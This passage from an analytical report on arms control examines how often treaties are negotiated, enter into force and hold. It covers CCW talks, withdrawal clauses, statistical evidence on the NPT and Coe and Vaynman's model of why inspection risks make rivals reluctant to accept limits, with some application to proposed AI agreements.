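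Even with a complete list of proposals, the success rate would depend on a judgement about how to count them. Bennett describes arms control as a series of continuing conversations, not isolated attempts, so a proposal that lapses in one decade and succeeds in another could count as one success, or as one failure and one success.

The CCW offers a cleaner count. Its members decide formally which subjects to take up, so failed talks leave a record, and the consensus rule has applied throughout. Since the mid-1990s they have held formal talks on six subjects:

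- Three ended with an adopted text. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, tightened the rules on landmines in 1996, and agreed in 2003 on how to deal with explosives left behind after a war.
- Two ended without one. Talks on anti-vehicle mines collapsed in 2006 over whether such mines must be detectable and stop working after a set time. The cluster munitions talks failed in 2011.
- The talks on autonomous weapons are still open.

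Therefore, 60% of the finished talks succeeded, or 50% if the talks on autonomous weapons count as a failure for now. That is better than the CCW's reputation suggests, but there are reasons to discount it. All three successes came in the first decade, and the parties have not adopted a protocol since 2003. The tally also leaves out every proposal that never received a mandate. Only the laser ban dealt with an emerging technology. The 2003 protocol is mostly about cleaning up after a war, which is easier to accept than giving up a weapon.

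The record looks weaker when measured per year of talks. The five finished talks took about 13 years in total and produced three texts, a rate of 23% a year. The autonomous weapons talks have taken another 13 years without producing a text, and including them halves the rate to about 12%.

The CCW does well on the second measure of success, whether the major powers join. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) lists the United States, Russia and China as parties to all three texts at the start of that year. It also lists five other arms control treaties that have opened to all states since 1995: the comprehensive test ban, the landmine and cluster munitions bans, the Arms Trade Treaty and the ban on nuclear weapons. The United States was party to none of these five, though China had joined the Arms Trade Treaty and Russia had ratified the test ban.

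All five were negotiated in processes where no single state could block the final text. Eight treaties are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the expectation that requiring consensus produces fewer treaties but gets more of the major powers to join them. A forecast that a treaty will be adopted is therefore little help in predicting whether the major powers will join, unless it also specifies the forum.

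### Fissile material and weapons in space

Other proposals have been under discussion for much longer than those on autonomous weapons. Two of the oldest are before the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva that decides by consensus.

One proposed treaty would end the production of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need. The UN General Assembly called for a halt as early as 1957. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but a committee met for only a few weeks in 1998. In 2009 the members adopted a work programme that included the negotiations, but Pakistan then blocked them from carrying it out. Pakistan objects that a treaty limited to future production would lock in India's larger stock of material. Because the dispute is about what the treaty should cover, more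 negotiating time does little to resolve it.

The other would keep weapons out of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but does not mention conventional weapons. The Soviet Union proposed a wider ban in 1981, and a committee of the Conference discussed the subject from 1985 to 1994 without a mandate to negotiate. Russia and China submitted a draft treaty in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The United States rejected the draft because it had no means of verification and did not restrict missiles fired at satellites from the ground, a type that China had tested in 2007.

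Both subjects are on this list because they stalled, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. They do show that states can leave a proposal open for decades without adopting it or giving it up. Bennett finds that supporters increasingly use the General Assembly to get around the deadlocked Conference.

### From adoption to entry into force

Once states have adopted a text, it usually becomes law. SIPRI's list has 21 entries for treaties open to all states. Leaving out the four that deal with genocide, the protection of war victims and the International Criminal Court, 15 of the remaining 17 (88%) have entered into force. The median time from signature, or opening for signature, to entry into force was about 20 months, and it stays the same if the two treaties not in force are counted as taking longer than all the others.

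One exception is a 1925 convention on the arms trade. It needed 14 ratifications and received 16, but many governments had made theirs conditional on ratification by others, so it never took effect. The other is the comprehensive test ban, which 176 states had ratified by January 2023, nearly six times as many as the cluster munitions treaty needed. But it requires ratification by 44 named states, and eight of them had not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification later that year.

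The entry-into-force clause thus matters more at this stage than the number of supporters. A treaty that requires ratification by the important states cannot enter into force until they do ratify it, which may never happen. If the clause requires only a certain number of ratifications, the treaty can be in force within two years, but possibly without the states whose weapons it concerns.

Individual governments also sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. Based on the Uppsala data, *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of signatories that had not ratified was 28% for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty. Newer UN figures cited in the paper are lower: 21 of 95 signatories (22%) for the nuclear weapons ban and 25 of 143 (17%) for the Arms Trade Treaty.

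They then tested whether a treaty's design predicts the gap. They found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether the treaty was bilateral or multilateral. Treaties with more verification had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps. This is consistent with negotiators telling Bennett that verification makes a treaty harder to conclude, because the Uppsala data include only treaties that were successfully negotiated. Governments that could not accept inspections may have blocked agreement much earlier.

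Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics explains most of the gap. They base this on other research and on individual cases, since their own data do not measure it. The clearest example is the United States, where ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the test ban treaty in 1999.

### How long successful negotiations take

Forecasters usually estimate how long a new agreement will take by averaging how long earlier ones took. A 2023 forecast for a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI training did this with five reference classes, weighted by how relevant the forecaster thought each one was.

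| Reference class | Weight | Mean years |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements on strategic nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover each main category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

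Multiplying each mean by its weight gives

(0.1 × 3.4) + (0.2 × 3.9) + (0.2 × 9.4) + (0.2 × 2.9) + (0.3 × 3.2) = 4.5 years.

The safeguards agreements, which set out the inspections that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of countries without nuclear weapons, contribute 1.9 of those years despite having only a fifth of the weight. They are hard to compare with the other four classes because their time is measured from when a country joins the treaty, whether or not it has begun to negotiate, to when the agreement enters into force. For the other classes, it is measured only to signature. A country with little nuclear industry may also have seen no reason to hurry.

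Excluding the safeguards agreements lowers the average to 3.3 years (2.66 divided by the other four classes' combined weight of 0.8). This is the better figure for the time from the start of talks to signature, but it counts some negotiations twice because the last class is a subset of the one above it.

The data for the two multilateral classes come from *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011), which measures how long states took to negotiate 168 agreements, from the first written proposal to signature. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli) presents similar data on 170 agreements from several policy areas, so most of those agreements probably have little to do with weapons.

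A more serious limitation of all five averages is that they include only negotiations that ended in an agreement. Suppose that states begin ten negotiations, sign four agreements after three years each and never finish the other six. The mean negotiating time is three years, but a new negotiation has only a 40% chance of producing an agreement within three years. The average of 3.3 years similarly measures how long successful negotiations take, but not how likely a negotiation is to succeed. It leaves out the fissile material talks, which have been open since 1995.

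The length of the commitment also seems to matter. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on many subjects. They found that states bargained twice as long over agreements without an end date as over those with a fixed or otherwise short term. Governments plausibly fight harder over provisions they expect to live with indefinitely. But they may also choose short durations for easier subjects, in which case adding an end date to a difficult treaty would save less time. The weapons bans in the earlier cases are all permanent, so the average negotiating time across all kinds of agreements probably underestimates how long such bans take.

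### Durations with the unfinished talks included

The next table lists the binding limits from the earlier cases, the other CCW talks and the stalled efforts. The years are the differences between calendar dates, and a plus sign marks talks still open at the end of 2026. The mandate is the first mandate to negotiate or, if states never gave one, the first to discuss the subject.

| Proposed limit | First proposal | Mandate | Result | Years from proposal | Years from mandate |
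|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban | 1968 | None | Adopted 1971 | 3 | – |
| Chemical weapons ban | 1968 | 1984 | Adopted 1992 | 24 | 8 |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | 1954 | 1994 | Adopted 1996 | 42 | 2 |
| Blinding laser ban | 1973 | 1994 | Adopted 1995 | 22 | 1 |
| Tighter CCW rules on mines | 1993 | 1994 | Adopted 1996 | 3 | 2 |
| Anti-personnel mine ban | 1996 | 1996 | Adopted 1997 | 1 | 1 |
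| Explosive remnants of war | 2000 | 2002 | Adopted 2003 | 3 | 1 |
| Cluster munitions ban (Oslo) | 1974 | 2007 | Adopted 2008 | 34 | 1 |
| Biological verification protocol | 1991 | 1994 | Abandoned 2001 | 10 | 7 |
| Anti-vehicle mines (CCW) | 2001 | 2001 | Abandoned 2006 | 5 | 5 |
| Cluster munitions protocol (CCW) | 1974 | 2007 | Abandoned 2011 | 37 | 4 |
| Fissile material cut-off | 1957 | 1995 | Open | 69+ | 31+ |
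| Weapons in space | 1981 | 1985 | Open | 45+ | 41+ |
| State cyber operations | 1998 | 2004 | Open | 28+ | 22+ |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | 2013 | Open | 13+ | 13+ |
| **Median, adopted only** | | | | **12.5** | **1** |
| **Median, all cases** | | | | **22** | **4.5** |

A standing committee negotiated the biological weapons ban without a separate mandate, so that case has no figure in the last column. For the anti-personnel mine ban, both periods start with Canada's invitation in 1996, although campaigners and some governments had wanted a ban before then.

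Including unfinished and abandoned talks nearly doubles the median time from first proposal and more than quadruples the median time from the mandate. Even these longer medians are minimums, because they are calculated as if open negotiations ended in 2026 and abandoned ones reached their goal when they stopped.

Four of the eight adopted treaties took between one and three years from first proposal to adoption, and the other four took between 22 and 42, so the median of 12.5 years is not typical of any of them. In the slower group, most of the delay came from waiting for political conditions to change, and the negotiations themselves were short. These figures depend on what counts as a first proposal.

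Times measured from the mandate are more consistent. Six of the seven treaties with a mandate followed it within two years, and the seventh, the chemical weapons ban, took eight. The four negotiations still open have each lasted at least 13 years. In this group, no talks lasting more than eight years have yet produced a treaty.

Much of the difference may come from the wording of the mandate. Ten of the 14 mandates were for negotiations, and seven of those led to a treaty. The other four, on anti-vehicle mines, space weapons, cyber operations and autonomous weapons, allowed only discussion or preparatory work for most of their history, and none has led to a treaty. These figures are not base rates, because several cases were included in the table because they succeeded or stalled. The choice of start dates also favours the successes. For example, the test ban is timed from the mandate to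 negotiate, which leaves out earlier discussions in the same body, whereas autonomous weapons are timed from the first informal meetings.

The pattern still makes sense, because governments that oppose a treaty can stop it most easily by refusing to open negotiations. Those that agree to negotiate have often accepted that there will be some result. This would explain why Russia fought in November 2026 to keep the word "negotiate" out of the new mandate on autonomous weapons.

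## Whether agreements hold once they are made

Most arms control agreements have lasted. Scharre and Lamberth rated 37 attempts since 1868, and 27 were still holding at least partly in 2022. But the agreements that capped the major powers' most important forces have all ended, and it is hard to tell how much the others changed what states did.

### Ratings of 37 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth list attempts at arms control from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even with a few violations. The table groups their entries from 1868 onwards by the wording of each rating.

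| Rating in 2022 | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 14 | Expanding bullets; poison; saw-backed bayonets; weapons in Antarctica; weapons of mass destruction in space; weapons on the moon; nuclear-free zones; nuclear weapons on the seabed; environmental warfare; anti-satellite weapons; neutron bombs; fragments invisible to X-rays; US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms; blinding lasers |
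| Largely or generally successful | 8 | Gas and germs in war (1925); nuclear tests; nuclear proliferation; biological weapons; exports for chemical and biological weapons; chemical weapons; anti-personnel mines; cluster munitions |
| Mixed or some success | 4 | Weapons causing superfluous injury; incendiary weapons; missile exports; conventional arms exports |
| Superseded by technology | 1 | Exploding bullets |
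| Later collapsed | 3 | Missile defences; intermediate-range missiles; conventional forces in Europe |
| Short-lived | 2 | Bombs dropped from balloons; size of navies |
| Failed | 5 | Gas shells (1899); bombing undefended cities; submarine ban; rules for submarine warfare; 1980 rules on landmines |

The first four rows contain 27 of the 37 entries (73%), and the first two contain 22 (59%). Some placements are debatable. For example, Scharre and Lamberth describe the rule on superfluous injury as "mixed, but generally successful", so it could move up a row.

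The entries also differ in how many agreements they cover. The one on strategic arms covers five, including SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified. If all five were counted separately and kept the same rating, the share would rise to 31 of 41, or 76%.

The rate is high mainly because almost every entry is an agreement that states had already reached. The only one marked as never ratified is the attempt to ban submarines. Three other entries involved no agreement at all. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonets in the First World War after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with them, and the two superpowers held back on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. All three count as successes, but historians notice unwritten restraint only when it happens, so entries of this kind could hardly count as failures.

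The list omits most failed proposals, including the talks on fissile material and the abandoned protocol on biological inspections. Adding the seven abandoned and open negotiations from the previous section's comparison would lower the share to 27 of 44, or 61%, and a complete list of failed proposals would lower it further. The 73% is therefore an estimate of the chance that an agreement will hold once states have made it. For a new proposal, a forecaster has to multiply it by the chance that states will reach an agreement.

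### Endings and exits since 2022

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recounts that Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier and accused the United States of non-compliance. Wan and colleagues note that the world's two largest nuclear arsenals now have no formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades. Counting the strategic arms entry as a collapsed agreement instead of a success lowers the share of agreements still holding to 26 of 37, or 70%.

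That is a small change in the rate, but it means that none of the five entries that limited the major powers' main forces is still working. The other four are the naval treaties and the treaties on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe. The bans on weapons in Antarctica, on the moon and on the seabed all hold, as does the ban on weapons of mass destruction in space, but these cover places where states had little use for the weapons.

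An agreement may have worked even if it later ended. The naval limits lasted about 14 years, the treaty on missile defences 30 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles 32. Scharre and Lamberth rate both missile treaties as successful during the Cold War, but both later collapsed, so a rating depends heavily on when it is made. Anyone rating the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2010 would have called it a success. The 26 surviving entries are censored cases too, since any of them could still end.

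Countries have also begun to leave the humanitarian bans. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, so "generally successful, with some exceptions" is still a fair rating. But many of those states have never needed landmines, and the treaty has lost some of the countries with the most reason to want them.

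Exits might encourage more exits. Kaplow's *Compliance* (2022), a chapter in a book on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), argues that governments judge a treaty by its track record. They become more willing to comply as years pass with few violations, and more willing to cheat if others do. Kaplow supports this with Japan's deliberations over nuclear weapons and with statistical tests on NPT members. The five departures from the landmine treaty fit this argument, but the countries that left are neighbours with the same fear of Russia and might have left at about the same time anyway.

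### How treaties let members leave

Arms control treaties are usually easy to leave legally. Finke surveyed the termination terms of six arms control treaties and several environmental ones and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty, such as having achieved its purpose. Most of the terms concern a single member's early withdrawal.

Several of the treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. The party must give notice and usually has to explain its reasons, but it alone decides whether the events qualify.

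| Treaty | Planned length | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice; ended 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | No exits |
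| Landmine treaty (1997) | Unlimited | 6 months | Five exits, 2025–26 |
| Cluster munitions treaty (2008) | Unlimited | 6 months | Lithuania left in 2025 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Expired 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | No exits |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three.

A notice period before withdrawal gives other governments time to change a member's mind. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and reversed the decision before the period ran out. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and left, though many governments do not accept that exit as valid. Russia had no way to stop President George W. Bush from taking the United States out of the missile defence treaty, which he argued hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states.

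The bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons are stricter about withdrawal. If a member is at war when its notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over, so Ukraine cannot leave the landmine treaty. In 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member may leave a treaty that has no exit clause if all the other members consent. Otherwise it has to show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. A change in circumstances justifies leaving only if nobody foresaw it, the old circumstances were an essential reason for joining, and the change radically transforms what the member still has to do.

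Governments are more willing to join a treaty with an easy exit, but they can also leave it more easily when it becomes a burden. Finke tries to balance the two in a proposed agreement to cap the computing power used to train AI. It would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when the cap could safely rise, and any member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Four months is about the fastest that anybody has built a data centre for the most advanced AI, so members could respond in time if an outsider started to catch up. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, most had longer notice periods. The drawback of a short period is that the remaining members would also have only four months to react if another member left to race ahead.

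Few governments use withdrawal clauses. North Korea was the only country to withdraw from the NPT in its first fifty years, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But a low number of withdrawals is weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly violating it, and so avoided the diplomatic consequences of leaving.

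### Agreements without oversight

Wan and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database into four groups by how much oversight they provide. In the group with the most oversight, an independent body can check what states report. In the second, states report on themselves, and in the third, members can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

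These figures are a quick first pass. Wan and colleagues produced them at a two-day online event in April 2026, where more than 20 teams worked with the Uppsala data, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. Another team might have divided the four levels differently, but the drop in new agreements with independent checks, from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s, is too large to be explained by coding choices.

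Wan and colleagues also argue that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse when trust breaks down. Their counts show how many agreements had oversight, not how long each kind lasted, so they do not test this claim. Scharre and Lamberth's cases do not support it well either. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and New START had intrusive inspections but are no longer in force, while the 1899 ban on expanding bullets has no formal verification and still holds. Some agreements need no formal verification because rivals can see violations for themselves, such as the construction of a battleship.

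Inspections may still be useful. States insist on them mainly where undetected cheating would be most dangerous, and those agreements come under the most strain when relations worsen. A fair test would compare agreements with and without inspections that cover equally valuable weapons, but there are too few of these for a reliable result.

### Do treaties change what states do?

A government that never wanted a weapon can join a ban on it and comply fully without giving anything up. If every member is like that, the treaty has a perfect compliance record but no effect. This problem affects all the ratings above, and political scientists have argued for two decades about how to correct for it.

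The best-known exchange on whether treaties constrain governments concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which commits members not to restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted it mostly complied. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether such a commitment constrains governments or merely screens for those already inclined to comply. Von Stein modelled the decision to accept Article VIII, including influences that researchers cannot observe directly, and concluded that the commitment did little by itself. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not disprove constraint. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. Their logic is right, but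 it does not show how large the constraining effect is.

The broadest evidence is discouraging. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a review of 224 quantitative studies of treaties. They could combine the results of 82 studies, covering 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier. To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, they converted each result into a z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. According to Poirier and Hoffman's policy summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance had measurable intended effects, while those on security, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and the environment did not.

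This result is weaker evidence about arms control than it sounds. The review covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes all the bilateral nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. A z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a large effect in a handful of countries can produce a small z-statistic. The review's findings also depend on how the original studies dealt with governments joining treaties they already meant to obey. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included a plan to compare results by study design, but this comparison cannot correct the results of studies that did not account for the problem.

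In the review, treaties had larger effects when researchers measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest this is because the negotiations themselves influence governments, but it is at least as likely that governments sign when they have already decided to change course.

Poirier and Hoffman also advise that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion. They found no comparable benefit from oversight, transparency or complaint procedures. But Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that none of the 28 treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian and maritime matters had enforcement mechanisms, and only two of the five environmental treaties did. The advice therefore rests on two environmental treaties.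 It may be right for weapons, but the review included no security treaty with enforcement mechanisms that could test it.

More direct evidence comes from the NPT, which researchers have studied more than any other arms control treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Disagreement is unsurprising because there are few nuclear programmes to study, and their secrecy makes it hard to know when they began. Changing the start date of one or two programmes can alter a study's result.

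Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to separate the NPT's effect from countries' reasons for joining it. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

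Matching can account only for factors that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their analysis the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question, because nobody assigns countries to treaties at random. The NPT probably did reduce proliferation, though by an uncertain amount. It also offers its members civilian nuclear technology and subjects them to inspections, so its effect is a poor guide to the effect of a prohibition alone.

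North Korea is the NPT's clearest failure by the usual measure, since it joined the treaty, cheated and built the bomb. Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that this measure is too narrow. In their view, the NPT and its inspectors had no power to punish anyone but did expose North Korea's violations, which gave the United Nations grounds to act and led to a 1994 deal with Washington. Exposing violations is easier than preventing them, and inspectors did not manage even that in Iraq, where they missed the weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Still, exposing North Korea's violations gave other governments about a decade to bargain with it before it left the treaty.

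## Why rivals seldom accept limits: the problem of inspection

Inspections can expose cheating, as they did in North Korea, but they also reveal things that an enemy could use in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less. A government can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections, so fear of cheating alone does not explain why such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman built a model to explain why a government might refuse inspections.

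### A deal without inspections

In each period of the model, states A and B divide a disputed benefit, such as territory or influence. A either offers B a share or takes costly action, which can mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B can spend money on new weapons. If the effort succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. Until then, A may or may not notice the effort. B also decides whether to allow monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors, or to stay closed and leave A to rely on spies and satellites.

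With no deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race. Under a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives it a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal with B closed is possible if and only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*N* − *P*).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *δ* | Discount factor: the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now |
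| *λ* | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period |
| *τ* | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded |
| *S* | Surplus: how much more the two states have between them under the deal than if it collapses |
| *k* | Cost to B of one attempt |
| *N* | What B can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons |
| *P* | What B gets if A catches it and the deal collapses |

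The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus the cost of trying to get them. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. A can offer B at most the surplus as a reward for complying. B loses that reward if its attempt succeeds, because A then knows that B cheated, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

If *δ* is 0.9, *λ* is 0.2, *k* is 0.1, *S* is 1 and the gain from arming, *N* − *P*, is 3, B's temptation to cheat is −0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2 × 3) = 0.44. If A detects 20% of failed attempts, B risks only 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32, so it cheats and no deal is possible. If A detects 60%, B risks 0.61 and the deal holds. The threshold is about 36%, so A can deter cheating without catching every attempt.

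The threshold rises when B can arm faster or would gain more from arming. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a country skilled in nuclear technology. A treaty that allowed it a hundred warheads would need less monitoring than one that allowed none, because a few secret warheads would change the balance of power much less if it already had a hundred.

### How opening up can break the deal

If A's spies and satellites are not good enough, B can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing of military value, this would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But they assume that periods are short, so B cannot get far before A reacts. In the example, raising the gain from arming from 3 to 6 would break the deal even if A detected every attempt, because the temptation to cheat would be 0.98 and B could lose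 at most 0.9. Perfect inspection may therefore not be enough for a weapon that one state can build before its rival can respond.

Inspectors usually do learn things of military value. A deal with B open must satisfy the first condition, with the higher detection chance and with *S* and *P* recalculated for a conflict that starts while B is open. It must also satisfy a second one:

1 + *δX* − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*D*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*).

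Here *X* is what A can expect from a conflict it starts while B is open, and *D* is what B gets without a deal after closing itself again. The right-hand side is the value of everything the two states can divide, now and in future. The left-hand side adds up what they could get by abandoning the deal, A by exploiting what it has learned and B by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The 1 is the current period's benefit, which they have already divided by the time they could abandon the deal. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can satisfy both states.

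With *δ* at 0.9, the states have 10 to divide. Suppose that conflict without inspections would be worth 7 to A and 2 to B, and that B could expect 5 once it had new weapons. The surplus and the gain from arming are then the same as before. If inspections raise A's prospects from 7 to 7.3 at B's expense, the left-hand side is 9.81 and a deal is possible. If inspections raise A's prospects to 7.8, the left-hand side is 10.26 and no deal is possible. With a 60% chance of detection, B would not cheat secretly in either case. The second deal fails because A would gain more by using what its inspectors had learned than by continuing to reward B. B expects this and keeps the inspectors out.

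An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter one side from cheating, but not so much that it tempts the other to attack or start an arms race. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and inspect, with similar results.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending was due to the problem of inspection.

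After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had strong reasons to cheat on its disarmament obligations and a record of doing so. The United States learned of much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Thorough inspections could have shown whether Iraq was still cheating, but Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. Iraq obstructed inspectors almost only at sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended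 its programmes by 1996.

This is good evidence that fear of exposure can lead a state to refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman go further and say that Iraq had no other reason to refuse them. That is less certain, because Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties of Washington and London needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Spies and newspapers could report a violation long before the ship was ready. The British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". Small breaches of the tonnage limits could have gone unnoticed, but they hardly mattered.

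Aircraft were much harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and armies were hard to limit because conscription gave countries large reserves of trained men. Inspections could have helped, and both Britain and France thought the Allies' close supervision of German disarmament after 1919 had worked. But Britain did not want its own forces inspected because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

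The British case fits the model only loosely. One of London's main worries was that France, a friendly power, would see how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. That is a drawback of openness, but a different one from giving an enemy an advantage in war.

Coe and Vaynman compare two failed Cold War negotiations with later successes on similar subjects. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long-range nuclear forces, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. SALT I, the strategic arms agreement of 1972, succeeded without inspectors because satellites had improved. It limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of missiles.

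The second comparison is between two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to evade detection by satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later mocked this as the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it could have sent Soviet inspectors to a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any inspections.

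By the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American engineers had found a narrower method of inspection. The Soviet Union made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same plant as the SS-25, which it would allow, and the first stages of the two missiles were identical. A scanner at the factory gate could measure the second stage through the closed canister, which would reveal which missile was inside but little else. Soviet leaders also concluded that the army opposed inspections mainly to hide its disorganisation. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated both countries' land-based missiles in this class.

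These comparisons support the model, but other things changed as well. The appendix notes that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was a reason to refuse it even if satellites could have monitored it perfectly. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of missile talks. It is also hard to judge how risky officials thought inspections were without being influenced by whether they eventually signed.

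### Political upheaval as an opening

The model is better at explaining which limits rivals can accept than when they will accept them. In her book, Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest, makes its rival less sure what to expect. The rival does not need to believe the new government is friendlier.

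Vaynman describes two routes to an arms control treaty. The first, risking, starts from distrust. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that an enemy would cheat on any deal, so they don't negotiate. After a change of leader, they lower their estimate to 60%. They still expect cheating, but a deal now has a reasonable chance of working, and strict inspections would limit the damage if it failed. Risking should therefore produce treaties with intrusive inspections. The second route, hedging, starts from fairly good relations. If the estimated chance of cheating rises from 10% to 40%, a government that relied on an informal understanding may want a written agreement with light monitoring, under which each side reports on its own activities.

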